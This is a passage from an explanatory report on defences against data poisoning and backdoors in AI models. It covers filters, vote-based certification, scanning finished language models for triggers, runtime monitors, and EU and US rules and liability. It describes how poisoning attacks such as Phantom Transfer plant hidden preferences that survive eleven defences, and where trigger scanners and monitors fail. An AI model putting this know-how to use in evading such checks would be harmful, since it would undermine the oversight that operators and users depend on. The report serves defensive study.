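Many filters compare training data with examples that someone has verified as clean, and they typically need 100 to 10,000 of them. Han and colleagues cite tests in which five of these filters failed badly when less than 1% of the supposedly clean set was poisoned. Their own method, SAGE (October 2026), needs far fewer clean examples because it also uses examples confirmed to be poisoned.

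SAGE first trains a network on a separate collection of pictures, so that similar pictures get similar features. It then gives each picture in the suspect dataset a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_j}}.$$

Here $s_j$ is the picture's similarity to verified example $j$, and $g_j$ is 1 if that example is poison and 0 if it is clean. The number $\tau$ controls how heavily the closest matches count. SAGE removes any picture that scores at least 0.5, which means it resembles the confirmed poison more than the clean examples.

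In the main tests, 500 of 50,000 small photographs were poisoned. The defender had 22 verified examples: two clean ones from each of ten classes and two that were poisoned. Against three targeted clean-label attacks, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average and cut the attacks' success rates from between 15 and 100% to at most 5%. It discarded no more than 2% of the data, and the trained models lost between 0.3 and 5.1 percentage points of accuracy. In one test, a rival filter did equally well against the attack but discarded about 20,000 photographs. SAGE was less effective against four backdoor attacks, whose success rates fell from around 90% to between 13 and 46%.

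Finding the first two poisoned examples may take the most work. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an inspector who picks pictures at random must examine about 200 to find two. If the inspector misses 86% of the poison, as professional annotators did in the test mentioned earlier, the number rises to more than 1,400. With the same miss rate and a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it exceeds 14,000. Han and colleagues did not test SAGE against attackers who know about it and make their poisoned pictures less alike. They also warn that it may work less well on medical images.

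### Poison that filters cannot find

Filters cannot recognise some poisoned data. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026) reported an attack that uses ordinary-looking fine-tuning examples to give language models a hidden preference, such as for a country or a politician. The attack survived 11 defences that work on the data, including a filter that had a full description of the attack and a defence that reworded every answer in the dataset. Some defences weakened the attack on particular targets, but none stopped it consistently.

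In most of these experiments the attacker supplied the whole dataset, and success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned rather than their number. The result therefore applies more to a dishonest data supplier than to an outsider who slips in a few hundred examples. The attack also changed opinions rather than security decisions.

Draganov and colleagues recommend adding records of origin, audits of the finished model and methods that examine its internal workings. When they asked models directly about their preferences in their own audits, a second model flagged a problem in every test of the ordinary attack, but also in 30% of tests of a clean model. The audits did much worse when the preference appeared only with a trigger.

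### Letting many models vote

Another approach is to accept that some poison will get through and limit the damage each example can do. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each part and let the models vote. A hash of each example determines its part, so adding one poisoned example can change at most one model's vote.

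Suppose that the company splits its 100,000 files among nine models, about 11,000 files each. Seven of them vote that a certain virus is harmful, and two vote that it is safe. In the worst case for the company, each poisoned file that the attacker adds turns one vote:

| Poisoned files added | Votes for "harmful" | Votes for "safe" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | Blocked |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | Blocked |
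| 2 | 5 | 4 | Blocked |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | Let through |

The vote tolerates two poisoned files, whatever they contain. In general, if the winning answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the number it tolerates is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

apart from a small correction for ties. Even a unanimous vote of nine tolerates only four. Altering an existing file counts as removing one and adding another, which can affect two models, so the vote in the table tolerates only one alteration.

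The company could use more models, but each would then learn from fewer files. If each of the nine models were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 98% of the time, but real models tend to make mistakes on the same difficult examples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) measured the effect of splitting up a set of 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 categories. One model trained on all the data was right 52.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% for a model trained on a ninth of it and 23.6% for a vote of nine such models.

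Accuracy falls less on easier tasks. When the correct category only had to be among a model's 100 best guesses, accuracy fell from 97% to 87%. A filter that chooses between "safe" and "harmful" would probably lose less accuracy than one that chooses among 1,000 categories. Training all nine models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single model, because each was smaller, but classifying pictures took four times as long.

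Using more models does not always give a stronger guarantee. With 50 models trained on German road signs, Levine and Feizi got 89% accuracy and could guarantee at least half of the answers against 20 added or removed pictures. With 100 models, accuracy fell to 56% and the guarantee to four pictures. The problem is worst with small datasets. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports just over 20% accuracy with 100 models on a small collection of linked data, although a modified method generally kept accuracy at 70 to 80%.

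The guarantee assumes that one poisoned example is enough to corrupt a model, but in practice an attacker usually needs many more. If a backdoor takes 250 examples per model, even when each model trains on less data, and the hash spreads them evenly, the attacker needs about 2,250 to corrupt nine models. In one of Wang and Feizi's tests, an attack using 1,281 pictures with a one-pixel trigger worked 67% of the time on a single model and less than 1% of the time on a vote of 16 models. With a large square as the trigger, it worked 99% of the time on both.

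Voting can also protect small language models. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), a vote of 20 models, each with about a billion parameters, reduced one attack's success rate from 35.7% to 1.5% when 10% of the human preference data was poisoned. But all 20 models have to run for every token, which would be very expensive for a large commercial model. A fundamentally better guarantee may not exist. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture holds, voting with the most data-efficient models comes within a constant factor of the best possible defense.

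### Scanning the finished model

A buyer who cannot see the training data can still search a model for backdoors. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters to test such searches. The defender in these tests knew which behaviour to look for but not the trigger. Three methods that search for the trigger mathematically never found it. A simpler method, which tries about 24,000 words or word fragments one at a time, ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 cases.

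Even that result is optimistic, because Hughes and colleagues put the trigger on the list of candidates. Trying each candidate on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million responses. If the trigger might be any pair of these candidates, the number rises to about 86 billion. Some models were also so easy to manipulate that ordinary words worked as well as the trigger. In one, 97% of random candidates made the model label harmful requests as safe.

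A Microsoft scanner did better on simple backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The largest models tested had 14 billion parameters, so the result does not show that the scanner works on leading commercial systems.

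Searching for a trigger is useless if the poison doesn't have one, as *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out. The false medical articles described earlier had no trigger. Scanners also transfer badly between fields. In the TrojAI program, Reese and colleagues found that methods for one kind of model needed substantial work to handle another. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those of a single team, but a buyer then has to run and maintain several.

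### Checking decisions as they happen

A company can also look for triggers while the model is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a monitor for language models that someone has fine-tuned with a small add-on file. In tests on almost 25,000 prompts, half of which contained a trigger, the monitor rejected 98.5% of those with a trigger and let through 96.6% of the rest.

Triggers are much rarer outside a test. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, the monitor would reject about 350 harmless prompts for every attack it stops. This may be acceptable if a user can rephrase the question, but not if a person has to investigate every alarm.

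Organisations can also add a second check to important decisions. A bank can phone the customer before making a large transfer, and a company can require a programmer's approval before an agent runs a command. If a backdoor works 95% of the time and an independent check catches 80% of the resulting errors, the attacker succeeds 19% of the time. These checks add delay and labor, so organisations tend to reserve them for a few decisions.

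### Who would still attack

Several imperfect defences can together discourage a criminal. The gang in the earlier example had a 20% chance of success. If its target halved each of the chances that the filter trains on the poison, learns the backdoor and stays vulnerable long enough, the gang's overall chance would fall to 2.5% and its expected gain to $5,000, far below its costs of $30,000. The same defences would not remove the incentive for a state that valued success at $50 million, because it would still expect to gain $1.25 million. Reese and colleagues advise organisations to combine careful sourcing of data, checks on a model's origin, filtering during use and continuous monitoring.

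### What the EU AI Act requires

Few rules deal with poisoning directly. The clearest is Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to resist tampering by outsiders. Where appropriate, providers of these systems must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and attacks on pre-trained components. Article 10 also requires them to keep track of where their data came from and to make the data as free of errors as possible.

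These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The duties fall on the provider, which is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. They cover some of the fields in the earlier sections and leave out others:

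| Use | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | High-risk |
| Detection of financial fraud | Exempt from the credit-scoring category |
| Identifying people at a distance | High-risk where the law permits it |
| Confirming that a person is who they claim to be | Exempt from the biometric category |
| Medical devices that need an outside assessment | High-risk |
| Spam filters and malware detectors | Not listed as high-risk |
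| Road vehicles | Mainly under separate vehicle rules |
| Purely military systems | Outside the Act |
| General-purpose language models | Separate duties, with stricter ones for the most powerful |

The list is based mostly on the harm an error could do to people's safety or rights, not on the attacker's gain. It therefore leaves out the malware and fraud detectors that criminals have the strongest reasons to poison, although general software security laws may still apply to them.

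### Advice from NIST and CISA

In the United States, the most relevant official guidance is voluntary. The 2025 taxonomy from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, gives developers common names for attacks and describes defenses and their limits.

In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *AI Data Security* with the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies recommend hashes, digital signatures and records of origin, and they discuss the risk that someone could buy expired domains. They also suggest that buyers of a finished model ask its developer for assurances about the training data. They address this advice especially to government bodies, defense contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, but it is not binding.

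In the final TrojAI report of January 2026, Reese and colleagues made a stronger recommendation, also non-binding, that a dedicated team or a certification body test models before anyone uses them in critical systems.

### Who pays for a poisoned model

A provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems under the AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. The fine does not compensate customers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, so individuals can claim for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, even if an attacker helped cause the harm.

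The directive does not compensate a business for its own losses, so a bank that bought a poisoned coding assistant would have to rely mainly on its contract, which may limit what the seller owes. The bank would also have to show that the model caused the loss, which is hard because poisoned training data leave few traces. If a volunteer released the model for free, the bank may have nobody worth suing.

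A vendor has less reason to spend on defence when its customers bear most of the loss from an attack. Suppose a vendor has 1,000 business customers and a successful attack would cost each of them $100,000. If the chance of such an attack is 1%, the expected loss is $1 million, so a defence that costs $200,000 and prevents the attack is worth buying. But if contracts make the vendor responsible for only 10% of the damage, its expected loss is $100,000, and it would save money on average by not buying the defence. Customers could require the defence in their contracts, but they would need a way to check that the vendor had used it.
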